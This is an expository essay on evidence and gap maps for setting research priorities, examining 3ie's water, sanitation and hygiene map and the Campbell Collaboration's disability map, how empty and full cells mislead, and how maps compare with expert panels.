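# Evidence and gap maps as a way to set research priorities, and their use for AI safety

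## What an evidence and gap map is

An evidence and gap map is a grid that shows where studies exist on a broad subject and where there are none. The rows usually list interventions, which are things a government or charity might do, and the columns list the outcomes it might want to change. Researchers search the literature by rules they set in advance and put each study in the cell for its intervention and outcome. Organisations in health, international development and environmental science have made these maps since the early 2000s, partly to help decide what research to do next.

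That decision often falls to a funder, who can pay for only a few of the many possible new studies. The funder can ask specialists which questions to fund, look at what researchers have already studied, or do both. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, an American grant-maker, faced this choice for programmes on adolescent sexual and reproductive health. It paid the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which funds and collects studies of development programmes, to map the field. The foundation wrote that it wanted the map to help set research priorities, though it added that such maps contain no recommendations. *3ie evidence gap maps* (Snilstveit, Bhatia and colleagues, 2017) reports that the finished map was soon helping to raise money for new evaluations in the areas where it showed few.

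### Rows, columns and cells

A map's framework is its list of rows and columns. White, Albers and colleagues (2020), in *Guidance for producing a Campbell evidence and gap map*, also include the filters, such as country or study design, that let a reader narrow down the studies shown. (The Campbell Collaboration is an international network that publishes reviews of research on social policy.) The team drafts the framework before searching for studies, though it may adjust some categories once the studies come in. Drafting it first lets the grid include rows that nobody has studied, so it can show gaps that a bibliography of existing work cannot. For this reason, Snilstveit, Vojtkova and colleagues (2013), in *Evidence Gap Maps*, the paper that set out 3ie's method, wanted the framework to cover every important intervention and outcome in the sector.

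Most maps hold two sorts of study. An impact evaluation estimates what an intervention caused, by comparison with what would have happened without it. A systematic review finds, appraises and combines all the research on one question by a stated method. Suppose a foundation wants to pay for research on schooling in poor countries, and its map looks like this (the numbers are invented):

| Intervention | Enrolment | Attendance | Test scores |
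|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payments to families | 24 evaluations, 3 reviews | 19 evaluations, 2 reviews | 9 evaluations, 1 review |
| Free school meals | 6 evaluations, 1 review (low confidence) | 11 evaluations, no review | 5 evaluations, 1 review |
| Coaching for teachers | none | 1 evaluation, no review | 8 evaluations, 1 review |

The cells that pair cash payments with enrolment and attendance form an evidence cluster. One more evaluation there would probably add little, unless it covered people the others had left out. Even a large set of studies can easily leave people out. 3ie's map for Hewlett held more than 150 studies, but Snilstveit and colleagues found large gaps when they filtered it for girls, boys or very young adolescents.

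The cell for school meals and attendance is a synthesis gap, which means it has several primary studies but no up-to-date, trustworthy review. Here the foundation would do better to pay for a review than for a twelfth evaluation. The neighbouring cell, meals and enrolment, has a review but is still a synthesis gap, because the people who appraised that review put little trust in its methods. A cell can also be a synthesis gap because its reviews are out of date. In 2017, 3ie treated a cell as a synthesis gap if its reviews were more than four years old or if new studies had appeared since.

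Coaching and enrolment make a primary gap, a cell with no primary studies or almost none (3ie calls this an "absolute gap"). A review would be useless there because it would have nothing to review. It is harder to decide whether the foundation should pay for an evaluation, because the cell looks the same whether everyone has overlooked the question or coaching teachers has so little to do with whether parents enrol a child that nobody thought it worth a study. An empty cell also doesn't show that an intervention fails, a misreading that Acosta, Kang and Shisler (2025) warn against in *Evidence Gap Maps as a Tool for Evidence-Informed Decision-Making*, their guide for the Inter-American Development Bank.

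Funders have acted on both sorts of gap. A 3ie map of agricultural risk showed little research on how to get farmers to take out crop insurance, and 3ie then funded 14 studies on it with British aid money. In a map of homelessness research, only 21 of 264 studies were reviews, and the British centre that had ordered the map then commissioned three more reviews.

Real maps are much bigger than the invented one. White and colleagues think the ideal map has 20 to 25 rows and 20 to 25 columns, which makes between 400 and 625 cells. The number of studies varies more. 3ie's *Evidence gap maps* page lists one map with 20 studies, on transparency in mining and other extractive industries, and another with about 1,900, on social and economic programmes across Africa. A study that measured several outcomes may appear in several cells, so the cell counts can add up to more than the number of studies.

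### What a map leaves out

The foundation cannot learn from the grid whether cash payments raise enrolment. The cell would look just as full if all 24 evaluations had found no effect. This is the main difference from a systematic review, in which reviewers extract and combine the results of each study. Mapmakers usually record only each study's type, subject and location. Saran and White (2018), in *Evidence and gap maps*, write that people who commission maps often misunderstand this difference, and they advise mapmakers to explain it at the start.

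Some maps do show what the studies found. The Evidence-Based Policing Matrix, which Cynthia Lum and colleagues built for police research, marks each study by the direction and statistical significance of its result. Saran and White are wary of this practice because it can lead readers into vote-counting, tallying successes against failures as though a small, weak study and a large, strong one deserved equal weight. The charitable foundation Porticus took a more careful approach when it commissioned a map on the abuse of children in institutions. It had the mapping team also write a guidebook with a short synthesis for every cell that held three or more studies.

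A map covers a broader subject than a systematic review but in less depth, so each study takes somewhat less work. In 2017, Snilstveit and colleagues estimated that a 3ie map takes three to six months and a systematic review twelve to eighteen. White and colleagues consider six to twelve months realistic for a map. They warn that the total work may approach that of a full review, because a broad subject means many more studies to sort.

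Critical appraisal means rating how far a study's methods allow its findings to be trusted. 3ie saves effort partly by appraising only reviews. Appraising one evaluation takes two to four hours, so the 557 evaluations in 3ie's updated map of forestry and land use would take at least 1,100 hours. But without appraisal, readers can't tell from the map whether a cluster of evaluations is good or poor. Saran and White recommend that mapmakers appraise every study when they have the resources.

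A map costs less per question than a review, so it makes sense to draw one before commissioning reviews. An early 3ie map of research on HIV and AIDS included two reviews of care and support programmes, but no study had met the criteria of either review. A map of primary studies would have shown this gap before anyone paid for the two reviews.

### Where the maps came from

Saran and White trace the first evidence maps to 2003. That year, a research centre at Yale published a nine-step mapping procedure it had developed for complementary and alternative medicine, and the EPPI-Centre, a British unit that specialises in research reviews, published a report on student learning that separated the map of the research from the synthesis of its results. In *What is an evidence map?*, Miake-Lye, Hempel and colleagues (2016) searched mainly medical and health databases and found only ten maps published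 by 2010, but eleven published in 2014 alone. About two thirds of the 31 definitions they collected included finding gaps as a map's purpose.

3ie made its first map in 2010, on how agricultural programmes affect health and nutrition, and has made more than 40 since. Its contribution was to combine the intervention-and-outcome grid, the appraisal of reviews and links to study summaries in one product. Other development agencies quickly adopted the format. 3ie (2018) made a map of these maps and found 55 finished and 18 under way. Health had the most, and transport had none.

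The Campbell Collaboration began piloting maps in 2017, using a design close to 3ie's but with a broader view of what a map could include. For example, its researchers have mapped studies of how homelessness services are delivered, with columns for barriers and aids to delivery instead of the usual outcomes. *Evidence and gap maps* (Saran, 2020) introduced Campbell's first two published maps, one of 396 studies on agroforestry, produced jointly with 3ie, and one of 166 studies on disability.

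Environmental scientists have made their own version of these maps since 2012, when the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence catalogued research on how organic farming and similar schemes affect wildlife in temperate regions. They call them systematic maps, and build each one around a searchable catalogue of studies, from which they draw grids and charts. 3ie has long used the term "evidence gap map", while Campbell uses "evidence and gap map". Usage elsewhere is even looser. *Key concepts and reporting recommendations for mapping reviews*, a survey of 68 guidance and methods papers, found that many of them discuss the overlapping names but few draw a firm distinction between them.

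### Asking the experts

The older way to choose research is to ask people who know the field. Expert elicitation does this with a set procedure, such as a survey or a Delphi exercise. In a survey, each panel member might rate research questions from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility, and the organisers rank the questions by average rating. In a Delphi exercise, the panel answers in rounds. After each round, members see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and may revise their own. Both methods are likely to be quicker and cheaper than making a map.

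Specialists tend to favour their own areas, which is one reason to distrust the result. Some want funding, and others have spent their careers on a topic because they sincerely think it is the most important one. White and colleagues describe a mild case from the drafting of frameworks, where people in the sector press for extra categories because they want to see "their interventions" named. A panel may also mistake a much-discussed topic for a well-studied one, because prominent work is easier to recall than obscure work.

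Besides, no expert has read everything. White (2021), in *The strategic use of evidence and gap maps to build evidence architecture*, describes a team that set out to map research on preventing violence among children. It expected 400 to 600 studies and found more than 2,000. This is only indirect evidence against expert panels, because the team misjudged the size of a literature. A panel could be wrong about the total by a factor of four and still be right about which topics have few studies. But that would require the missed studies to be spread fairly evenly across topics, which seems unlikely because some kinds of work are much easier to miss than others. Acosta and colleagues report, from a first analysis, that about 45% of the items in the Inter-American Development Bank's own catalogue have no citation in Google Scholar, and a panel will probably not remember many of those.

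Experts can judge whether a question is worth answering, which a count of studies cannot show. Someone who has worked in schools can say whether coaching teachers could plausibly affect enrolment, whether any ministry would act on the answer, and whether a research team could get the data. Mapmakers accept that maps don't replace this judgment. White and colleagues expect funders to read a map alongside their own priorities, and Acosta and colleagues present maps as a complement to what specialists know from experience. These are the opinions of people who make maps, however, and neither guide tests whether funders choose better with a map.

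Experts also help design the map itself. For its map on climate change, 3ie drafted a framework from the literature and interviews, then revised it in response to comments from funders and policy makers at a workshop. If everyone consulted overlooks a topic, the map may have no row for it, and the lack of research on it will not appear as a gap.

A map might replace expert judgement, complement it or correct it. Maps from development, social policy and environmental science give some evidence on which of these is possible, as do a few partial maps of AI safety, the research that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. A map could replace an expert panel only if the grid showed which empty cells were worth filling. Complementing a panel is easier. Sweden's agency for health technology assessment did this when it listed the gaps in research on treating attention deficit hyperactivity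 disorder, then held a consultation to pick the ten most important. Correction is the hardest to demonstrate, because it requires a case in which specialists had ranked the priorities, a map showed they were wrong about what researchers had already studied, and the ranking changed as a result, or should have.

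## How 3ie builds a map: water, sanitation and hygiene

Whether a map can correct a panel of specialists depends partly on how much of the map is specialist opinion. One way to find out is to look at how a single map was made. 3ie has mapped research on water, sanitation and hygiene several times. *Interventions promoting uptake of water, sanitation and hygiene (WASH) technologies* (Chirgwin, Cairncross and colleagues, 2021) describes one of those versions step by step, including where the team departed from its plan.

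The sector covers wells, taps, water filters, latrines, sewers and soap, along with campaigns to persuade people to use them. The team cites an estimate that a lack of these things leads to 1.6 million deaths a year. The map collects studies of what programmes in low- and middle-income countries have achieved. 3ie wanted it to help funders choose which new evaluations and reviews to support.

### Scope and framework

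A 3ie team first decides what the map is for. Snilstveit and colleagues advised in 2013 that a map meant mainly for policy makers can include only systematic reviews, as 3ie's HIV map did, because policy makers shouldn't generalise from single studies. A map meant to show where research is missing has to also include primary studies, as the water map does.

Next comes the framework. Under the 2013 method, the team reads the policy documents of the main organisations in the field, looks for classifications that people already use, and consults academics, policy makers, practitioners and funders. The columns should follow the causal chain, from early effects such as a change in behaviour to final ones such as better health, and should end with cost-effectiveness. (The water map has no column for cost-effectiveness.)

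Chirgwin and colleagues describe each programme by the technology people end up with, how the programme gets it to them, where they use it and who they are. For example, a charity can build a latrine for free, or a lender can help a family buy one. In what practitioners call community-led total sanitation, an organiser brings a village together to talk about where people defecate, until social pressure moves them to build their own latrines. The team used the delivery method for the map's rows and made the technology, place and users filters. 3ie (2019) explained in a brief on the map that debate in the sector had moved since the early 2000s from which technology works towards how to get people to take it up and keep using it.

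The published framework has eleven rows. Five are ways to raise demand: health education, two kinds of campaign that use emotion or social pressure, subsidies and small loans, and legal bans. Four concern supply: giving hardware away, improving how the current provider runs, changing who owns the utility, and helping small independent providers into the market. The other two cover decentralised schemes, in which a community helps run its own supply, and combinations of mechanisms. Of the nineteen columns, eight cover behaviour, such as washing hands or using a latrine, and the rest cover health, nutrition, deaths, schooling, work, income and political engagement. That makes 209 cells, about half as many as the smallest map White and colleagues consider ideal.

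Staff from four organisations advised on the grid and on the rules for including studies. They came from the Aga Khan Foundation, the charity WaterAid, the research consortium SHARE, and the Water Supply and Sanitation Collaborative Council, which funded the work. The team then published its plan. Later, a peer reviewer persuaded the team to regroup the rows under supply and demand.

The rules for admitting studies shape the map as much as the rows do. An evaluation normally needed a comparison group, but the team relaxed this rule for two outcomes. For time savings, it accepted simple before-and-after measurements, because a family with a new tap stops walking to the well at once and little else could explain the change. For deaths, it accepted case-control studies, which compare people who died with people who did not, because few trials set out to measure deaths accurately. Such a trial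 might have to withhold treatment from sick children. The team left out studies of epidemics and studies that measured only knowledge or attitudes. It also left out studies of programmes that included deworming or extra food, unless they gave a separate result for the water, sanitation or hygiene part.

### Searching and screening

Snilstveit and colleagues allow a lighter search when the map is mainly meant to guide research funding, and ask for a thorough one when it is meant to inform policy. They support lighter searches by citing a test by the Global Evidence Mapping Initiative, in which a simple search returned far fewer records than a very broad one but missed nothing significant. This advice seems backwards for a map of gaps, because an overlooked study matters most when it is the only one in its cell. The cell then looks empty, and a funder may pay to fill a gap that doesn't exist.

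In February 2018, Chirgwin's team searched eleven academic databases and four trial registries. It also searched the websites of a dozen development organisations and the reference lists of the reviews it had found. In May 2020 it checked which of the studies under way in 2018 had since been published.

After removing duplicates, the team had 13,458 records. To avoid reading them all, it trained a classifier on 300 of them to rank the rest by likely relevance. Two authors then read titles and abstracts from the top of the ranking until they found none to include in 100 consecutive records. As a check, they read a random 100 of the remaining records. In all, people read 1,798 records, and the team estimates that this method saved almost 90% of the work.

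Even if all 100 sampled records were irrelevant, that check can't rule out, at the usual 95% level, that as many as 3% of the roughly 11,600 unread records, or about 350, were relevant. The true number is probably far lower, because the classifier had ranked these records last. But in earlier tests that the team cites, such software often saved up to 70% of the work but missed 5% of the relevant studies, and here the team saved more than 70% of the work.

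A method that ecologists use to count animals gives better evidence that the search worked. Two earlier reviews had looked for studies of how to promote sanitation, apparently without knowing of each other. The first included 18 studies and the second 28, with nine in common. The second review found half of the first one's studies, so it presumably found about half of all the relevant studies, which would put the total near 56. Chirgwin and colleagues estimated 55, with a 95% confidence interval from 39 to 101, and their own search found 53.

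They call the estimate remarkably accurate, but the interval is so wide that the close match must be partly luck. The two reviews also accepted different study designs, which reduces the overlap and so inflates the estimate. And the method can count only studies that such searches can find, so it would miss, for example, a report kept in a ministry's filing cabinet.

### Coding, appraisal and display

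Two authors coded each study's mechanism, technology, outcomes, design, country and population. A study can appear in many cells. For example, *What factors affect sustained adoption of safe water, hygiene and sanitation technologies* (Hulland, 2015), a review of 44 evaluations, appears in at least five rows.

Coders also have to use judgement when choosing between rows. 3ie's *Water, sanitation and hygiene (WASH) evidence gap map* (2018), the version before the regrouping, had a row for hardware that came with an "intensive" campaign of health messages, so a coder had to decide how much messaging counted as intensive. Piloting the coding form and having two people fill it in, as this team did, makes these decisions more consistent, but the border between rows is just as arbitrary.

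Under 3ie's method, two people assess each systematic review against a checklist, and a third person with expertise in reviews checks the result. The review is then rated high, medium or low confidence. Chirgwin's team used a more demanding checklist than 3ie's earlier one. It also covered whether reviewers had worked from a theory of how the programme was supposed to succeed, and whether they had used qualitative research. The team rated five reviews high confidence, 13 medium and 22 low. Most of the low-rated reviews had largely kept to published literature, where studies with positive results are more likely to appear. Even the five high-confidence reviews could not support strong conclusions for policy. They included only randomised trials and usually found few of them.

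Snilstveit and colleagues described the standard display in 2017. Each cell contains bubbles, which are larger where there are more studies. Grey bubbles show evaluations. Bubbles for reviews are green, orange or red depending on their confidence rating, or blue if the review is still under way. A large grey bubble with a red one beside it, or with no coloured one, marks a synthesis gap. Readers can open a summary of any study from its bubble.

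### What the water map shows

The finished map contains more than 350 evaluations and 43 reviews. The paper's abstract gives 367 completed or ongoing evaluations, while its results section gives 359 completed and 22 ongoing. The evaluations span 83 countries, but about a third were in Bangladesh, India or Kenya. Nearly three quarters date from after 2008, the International Year of Sanitation, when attention and money from large donors such as the Gates Foundation drew more researchers to the field.

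Chirgwin and colleagues report these counts of evaluations:

| What the evaluations measured, or where they took place | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Diarrhoea | 186 |
| Acute respiratory infection | 35 |
| Deaths | 27 |
| Time saved by better water supply | 23 |
| Behaviour a year or more after the programme | 19 |
| Measures of income | 14 |
| Work and wages | 6 |
| Psychosocial health and safety | 4 |
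| Pain or strain from carrying water | 1 |
| Facilities in schools | 39 |
| Facilities in clinics and hospitals | 1 |
| Results for people with disabilities | 0 |

About half of all the evaluations measured diarrhoea. Free hardware and health education remain the most common mechanisms, so the fullest cells are almost certainly the ones where those two rows meet the diarrhoea column. Researchers have hardly studied clinics or people with disabilities, but a reader who looked only at the grid would miss these gaps because both are filter settings.

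The map also showed synthesis gaps. No review had combined the 27 evaluations that measured deaths, although death accounts for most of the harm from bad water and sanitation. Two of the mapmakers had already begun one, using the studies they had collected for the map. The team also asked for reviews of facilities in schools and of time savings.

### Why a cell may be empty

An empty cell has at least six possible explanations, and only one of them is a reason to pay for a study.

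A grid pairs every row with every column, even where no one would expect a connection. A legal ban on open defecation, for example, has no obvious effect on how long a household spends fetching water, so that cell could stay empty without loss. But funders can dismiss a pairing too quickly. An earlier review of handwashing and respiratory illness found no studies from low- and middle-income countries, and a funder who thought of hygiene as protection against stomach infections might have dismissed that cell as meaningless. Researchers have since produced 35 evaluations that measure respiratory infection, 31 of them after 2008, and Chirgwin's team wants more because pneumonia and influenza kill so many people.

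In other cases the pairing makes sense but the study is very hard to do. Only three evaluations took place in refugee camps or emergencies. The team suspects that camps have too little water for hygiene studies and too little space to build latrines densely enough to affect health. An ordinary trial includes too few people with disabilities to detect effects on them.

Often, though, a study that is infeasible by the usual method could be done another way. The team suggests pooling results for people with disabilities across several trials, and points out that researchers could work in special schools. To study deaths, it recommends natural experiments, in which an accident of policy or geography determines who gets a service. For example, researchers could use existing household surveys to compare villages on either side of an administrative boundary. Only 11 evaluations in the map used designs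 of this kind. Snilstveit and colleagues also proposed checking feasibility by laying a map of planned development projects over the map of studies, since researchers can't fill a cell with an evaluation until someone plans to run a programme they can evaluate.

A cell can also look empty because researchers never published their work. The team knew of an unpublished hand sanitiser trial by the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble from an earlier review, and could include it only because the abstract contained enough detail. Presumably there are other unpublished trials that the team had not heard of. Researchers also leave results out of the papers they do publish. Only 19% of the evaluations reported any outcome separately by sex, though many more must have recorded participants' sex. The team would have included harmful effects but found no study that reported any, though some programmes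 may still have done harm.

The map also misses studies that a search could have found. Chirgwin and colleagues searched only in English, and they give an example of what this can leave out. Of the 12 studies in a sanitation review for the Cochrane Collaboration, which publishes reviews of health research, seven came from a search of Chinese databases and had appeared in no other sanitation review. The map's search is also out of date. The team followed up trials that were under way in 2018, but it thinks it very likely missed evaluations that researchers have since designed retrospectively, because those aren't registered in advance.

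Sometimes the team has read a relevant study, but its rules exclude the study or place it elsewhere on the map. The map has one evaluation of pain from carrying water and none of lasting injury to muscles and joints. In a study in Gujarat, India, women told researchers they had fewer back problems after their slum was upgraded and they no longer had to carry buckets. The team excluded this study because its evidence came from interviews, not measurements. It also excluded a large trial called SHINE, which combined water and sanitation with infant nutrition. A trial that combines health education with subsidies is included, but it appears in the row for combinations and not in the subsidies row.

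In the remaining cells, a study would make sense and be feasible, but nobody has done one. Clinics and hospitals seem to be a real example. The World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF estimate that 26% of health facilities worldwide have no improved water source and 16% have no soap and water for washing hands. Chirgwin's team found one controlled evaluation of handwashing supplies in these settings and none of any other technology.

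The other explanations don't fit this gap well. Dirty hands in a clinic can spread infection. Studies in institutions are feasible, since evaluations of school facilities rose from two before 2008 to 39. The team had also extended its search to health facilities. The main doubt is that the team excluded medical hygiene, such as sterilising wounds, and may have excluded some useful hospital research as a result.

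Latrines are another likely case. People who build a latrine often return to open defecation, and a programme achieves little if they do. Yet only about five evaluations checked latrine use or open defecation a year or more later. Most of the 19 studies of lasting behaviour looked at handwashing.

In both cases the grid only identified a candidate gap. To rule out the other explanations, someone had to know how infections spread, what researchers can do in a school, and what the search had covered. Whether the missing study would be worth its cost is a separate question.

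### Full cells that need better studies

A cell with many studies can also be misleading. Most of the 186 evaluations that measured diarrhoea relied on what parents and other carers told an interviewer. Carers may give the answer they think the interviewer wants or, after several visits, report no illness just to make the interviewer leave. After researchers published evidence that repeated surveys distort the answers, the average number of survey rounds in such studies fell from 23 to 7. Reviews suggest that chlorinating water at home cuts diarrhoea by a fifth, or perhaps not at all after adjusting for this kind of bias.

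The Cochrane sanitation review that searched Chinese databases could not combine the results of its 12 studies. Villagers who share a well and habits tend to fall ill together, so 1,000 people in ten villages give a researcher much less information than 1,000 people chosen individually. None of the 12 studies accounted for this in its calculations.

3ie doesn't normally appraise the evaluations in its maps, so the maps wouldn't show any of this. Chirgwin's team went a little further and checked each evaluation for six weaknesses from an old critique of the field, such as having no control group or too few villages. The team found real improvement in the median number of villages or other clusters per study, which rose from 10 in studies up to 2008 to 31 in later ones. But only two of 54 forward-looking studies by social scientists reported how many participants had joined, dropped out and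 stayed to the end. Without those figures, a reader can't tell whether the people who left were the ones for whom the programme had failed.

One trial that measured infection from medical samples might add more to the evidence on diarrhoea than ten more trials based on parents' reports, so a funder would be wrong to treat the diarrhoea column as complete.

### How the framework decides which gaps appear

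3ie published its first map of this sector in 2014, with money from Japan's development agency. Its rows were technologies, it covered only homes and communities, and it did not treat behaviour as a main outcome. The *Evidence and Gap Map Protocol* of 2018, the plan for the next version, added behaviours and health facilities. The 2020 version added legal reform as a category (Waddington, Chirgwin and colleagues, 2020, *Water, Sanitation, and Hygiene (WASH) Evidence Gap Map*). Between the first map and the 2021 paper, the team found at least 250 more evaluations and 20 more finished reviews. Some of that growth must come from the wider scope rather than new research.

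The new framework also changed which gaps the map showed. Researchers had barely studied clinics in 2014 either, but the first map did not cover clinics, so the gap did not appear. The team added them to match the priorities of WHO and UNICEF, which had begun to monitor water and sanitation in public institutions. The gap in research on the return to open defecation likewise became visible once behaviour had its own columns. Both changes to the grid reflected people's judgements about what mattered.

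The map still doesn't cover workplaces, markets, streets or bus stations, and the team recommends mapping them. *Mapping water, sanitation and hygiene achievements to prosperity, stability, and resilience* (Prasad, van Buskirk and colleagues, 2022) sets out a plan for another 3ie map of the sector, which would connect it with much broader social goals. A funder using that map could reasonably set different priorities.

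The people who make these choices often have a stake in the field. Cairncross had helped to develop sanitation and hygiene programmes and had led some of the studies in the map, and both he and Waddington had led reviews in it. Other team members decided whether to include their work and how to rate it. This guards against bias in the coding but not in the choice of rows and columns, on which the funder also gave its views. There is no sign that anyone shaped the framework to suit themselves, but the procedure's only check against this is to publish the plan and invite comments.

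Publishing the plan helps, because anyone can read the 2018 protocol and object that a row is missing, whereas a panel's ranking seldom reveals which topics nobody thought to raise. Once the framework is fixed, the specialists also lose control of much of what follows. They could choose to make deaths a column and clinics a filter, but they had no say in how many evaluations the search would find, which turned out to be 27 for deaths and one for clinics.

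## How the Campbell Collaboration makes and uses maps: disability

3ie's water map team published its plan in advance and asked specialists to comment on the grid. The Campbell Collaboration's written guidance for maps includes both steps and adds other checks on the judgement of the people who sort the studies. Its map of research on disability followed most of that guidance. The map is also useful for studying whether anyone acts on a finished map, because the British government paid for it and soon spent more money on the same subject.

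### What Campbell asks of mapmakers

White and colleagues expect the team to publish a protocol that states the eligibility criteria, the map's rows and columns, the search methods, and the coding form. The team should first try the form on 20 to 30 studies. If a study fits no category, White and colleagues prefer widening an existing category to adding one, because coders find it harder to choose between many narrow categories.

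Stakeholder consultation means asking the people who will fund or use the map for their views. White and colleagues want an advisory group of policy makers, practitioners and researchers to help set the scope, comment on the framework and suggest places to search. They think the funder's views matter most. White's reason is that funders who help design a map are more likely to use it. Helping with the design also gives funders influence over which gaps can appear, as it did for the funder of 3ie's water map.

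In double coding, two people sort each study separately and then resolve their differences. White lists this among the principles that maps share with systematic reviews, though the 2020 guidance specifies double checking only for screening search results. The guidance recommends critical appraisal of every study but doesn't require it. It also recommends updating a map every year, compared with every three years for a systematic review, because a map covers a broader subject and so goes out of date sooner.

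Few maps meet all of these standards. *What are the methodological characteristics of evidence and gap maps?* (Fredlund, Rogers and colleagues, 2024) examined 145 mapping studies published from 2010 to 2021, two thirds of them on health. Only 42% reported a protocol, 48% involved stakeholders and 9% mentioned a plan for updates. Some teams may have done more than they reported.

The lack of updates is a serious problem for anyone setting research priorities. Saran and White consider a map less useful for that purpose once it is more than two or three years old. Sightsavers, a charity that works on eye health and disability, updates its maps of eye research only every three or four years. A full update takes 6 to 10 months, according to *Study protocol for evaluating automation of systematic review processes* (Virendrakumar, Waddington and colleagues, 2026), which describes a plan to test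 whether AI tools can do some of the work.

### The disability map's framework

About a billion people have a disability, and 80% of them live in low- and middle-income countries. Saran, White and Kuper (2020), in *Evidence and gap map of studies assessing the effectiveness of interventions*, mapped research on programmes for them and their families. The three were from Campbell and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. The Department for International Development (DFID), then Britain's aid ministry, funded the map through a research programme called CEDIL. CEDIL had commissioned 3ie's map of maps to find neglected subjects, and then agreed with DFID on three topics: disability, transport and access to justice.

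Saran and colleagues started from the WHO's matrix for community-based rehabilitation, which covers health, education, livelihood, social life and empowerment (including self-help groups and political participation). They used these five areas for both rows and columns, and added a sixth group of rows, advocacy and governance, because it was important to DFID's approach. They then subdivided these groups into 24 rows and 34 columns, which gave the framework 816 cells.

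Three specialists commented on it: a professor of disability research, a manager at the charity Humanity and Inclusion, and the head of a public health institute in India. The professor had long been involved in the disabled people's movement, but none of the three appears to have represented an organisation run by disabled people. The WHO matrix probably limited the harm from this omission, because it describes what people with disabilities ought to have, whether or not researchers have studied it. The grid therefore had columns for stigma, voting rights and control over one's own money.

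The team published its protocol as *Effectiveness of interventions for people with disabilities in low- and middle-income countries*. The map includes impact evaluations and systematic reviews published since 2000. It excludes studies of drugs and other clinical treatments for the underlying condition, interview-based research, and surveys of how common disabilities are. Because studies were scarce, the team also accepted before-and-after comparisons with no control group.

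The search in early 2018 returned more than 46,000 records. Software ranked them by likely relevance, then people screened about 9,600 titles and abstracts and found 100 eligible studies. The team found 35 more by checking references and the studies covered by the reviews, and another 31 in reports published outside the usual journals. So 40% of the final 166 studies came from outside the main database search, which suggests that research on disability is scattered and that the team probably missed some of it.

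### Where the studies are

The map contains 107 evaluations and 59 reviews. Saran and colleagues give these totals for the broad categories, with evaluations first and reviews second:

| Intervention | Health outcomes | Education outcomes | Livelihood outcomes | Social outcomes | Empowerment outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 58 / 44 | 10 / 9 | 6 / 6 | 17 / 14 | 1 / 2 |
| Education | 9 / 10 | 21 / 11 | 0 / 2 | 7 / 7 | 0 / 0 |
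| Livelihood | 6 / 5 | 2 / 3 | 9 / 10 | 3 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Social | 11 / 17 | 6 / 8 | 3 / 2 | 14 / 12 | 1 / 1 |
| Empowerment | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 2 |

The published totals leave out advocacy and governance.

The largest cluster of studies covers the effects of health programmes on health, mainly on mental health and cognitive development, which 93 studies measured. The map has almost no studies of empowerment. It also has only one study of programmes to help people become self-employed, three that measured access to devices such as hearing aids, and seven that measured stigma. India, China, Iran and Turkey account for 52 of the 107 evaluations, and low-income countries for nine.

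Unlike 3ie, the team appraised the evaluations as well as the reviews. It scored each evaluation on six points, including design, sample size and dropout rate, and used the lowest score as the overall rating. This rule gave 78% of the evaluations a rating of low confidence. The rule is harsh, since a large trial that failed to report dropouts would rate no higher than a tiny study with no control group, and half of the evaluations didn't report them. But about three quarters also had samples of fewer than 30, so most of them were weak. Only 13 evaluations rated high, 11 of them in health. So even in health, the fullest part of the map, a funder might still pay for a large trial of a kind of rehabilitation that researchers have tried only on small groups.

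The reviews did better. Of the 56 finished ones, the team rated 18 high, 16 medium and 22 low.

### What the grid hides

The most common education outcome, measured in 36 studies, was "social and life skills development", and most of the studies were not about whether children with disabilities take part in ordinary schooling. The narrower columns show this gap, but following the advice to prefer broad categories can hide it. The education cells look fairly full, so someone who looked only at the totals would think that researchers had covered schools.

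The counts of reviews are more misleading, because the team included reviews based on what the reviewers were looking for, regardless of what they found. Only 17 of the 59 reviews contained any study that met the map's criteria. Twenty found research only from rich countries, 16 found studies from poorer countries that were too old or had the wrong design, and five found nothing. So at least 27 of the 44 reviews in the fullest cell contain no study that the map would accept, and that cell could still be a synthesis gap.

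White and colleagues, whose guidance came out ten months after the map, write that users are "surprised, disappointed or annoyed" to come across empty reviews. They suggest sorting reviews by the studies they contain or giving the empty ones a different colour.

Saran and colleagues found another gap through two rapid reviews of the map's studies. Most of the programmes tried to change the person, for example by teaching social skills, and few tried to change the person's surroundings, for example by preparing a school to take a child with a learning disability. DFID and other agencies had by then committed to removing barriers in people's surroundings, so Saran and colleagues call the lack of evidence "a very striking gap". The map didn't show this gap because no row or column recorded what a programme tried to change. A filter would have shown it if the team had thought to include one when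 they designed the coding form.

A map's write-up can contain mistakes even when the studies are double coded. The executive summary of this map says that most studies concern physical impairments, but the results section puts the share at 27%, compared with 60% for mental or intellectual impairments. A funder who read only the summary could conclude that mental health was the neglected area, although it has more studies than any other.

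### What the mapmakers recommend

Saran and colleagues ask for more evaluations of livelihood and empowerment programmes, more research in low-income and conflict-affected countries, and more on people with visual or hearing impairments. They would like evaluations to measure a wider range of outcomes, so that one study fills several gaps. They also want research on programmes that try to secure disabled people's rights, and suggest ways to evaluate them. For a community programme, researchers could assign whole communities at random. For a national programme, which the government can't withhold from a control group, they could encourage randomly chosen people to take part and compare them with everyone else.

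The paper doesn't rank these. It describes the map as a first step and asks the main funders and researchers to agree on priorities among themselves.

### Whether maps change decisions

White's 2021 paper for CEDIL is the fullest account of what funders have done with maps, and it covers the disability map in some detail. DFID commissioned three rapid reviews of the studies in the map, on education, livelihoods and social inclusion. Sightsavers, which was running a disability programme for DFID, used the gaps and the reviews to shape its projects and their evaluations. The London centre that helped make the map won DFID's contract for new disability research.

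Fuller reviews followed on all three topics. The team published a protocol for the social inclusion review (Saran, Hunt and colleagues, 2021, *Effectiveness of interventions for improving social inclusion outcomes for people with disabilities*) and finished the reviews on livelihoods (Hunt, Saran and colleagues, 2022, *Effectiveness of interventions for improving livelihood outcomes for people with disabilities*) and education (Hunt, Saran and colleagues, 2025, *Effectiveness of interventions for improving educational outcomes for people with disabilities*).

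People used the map, but it is less clear that it changed what they did. DFID was about to host an international summit on disability and launch two funds for disability work, so it would probably have paid for research on the subject anyway. The map may have influenced the choice of education, livelihoods and social inclusion as topics. Those choices make sense given the map, which showed that health already had 45 reviews and empowerment had almost nothing to review. But an official who cared about inclusion could have picked the same three without it. White doesn't report what DFID had planned before it saw the map.

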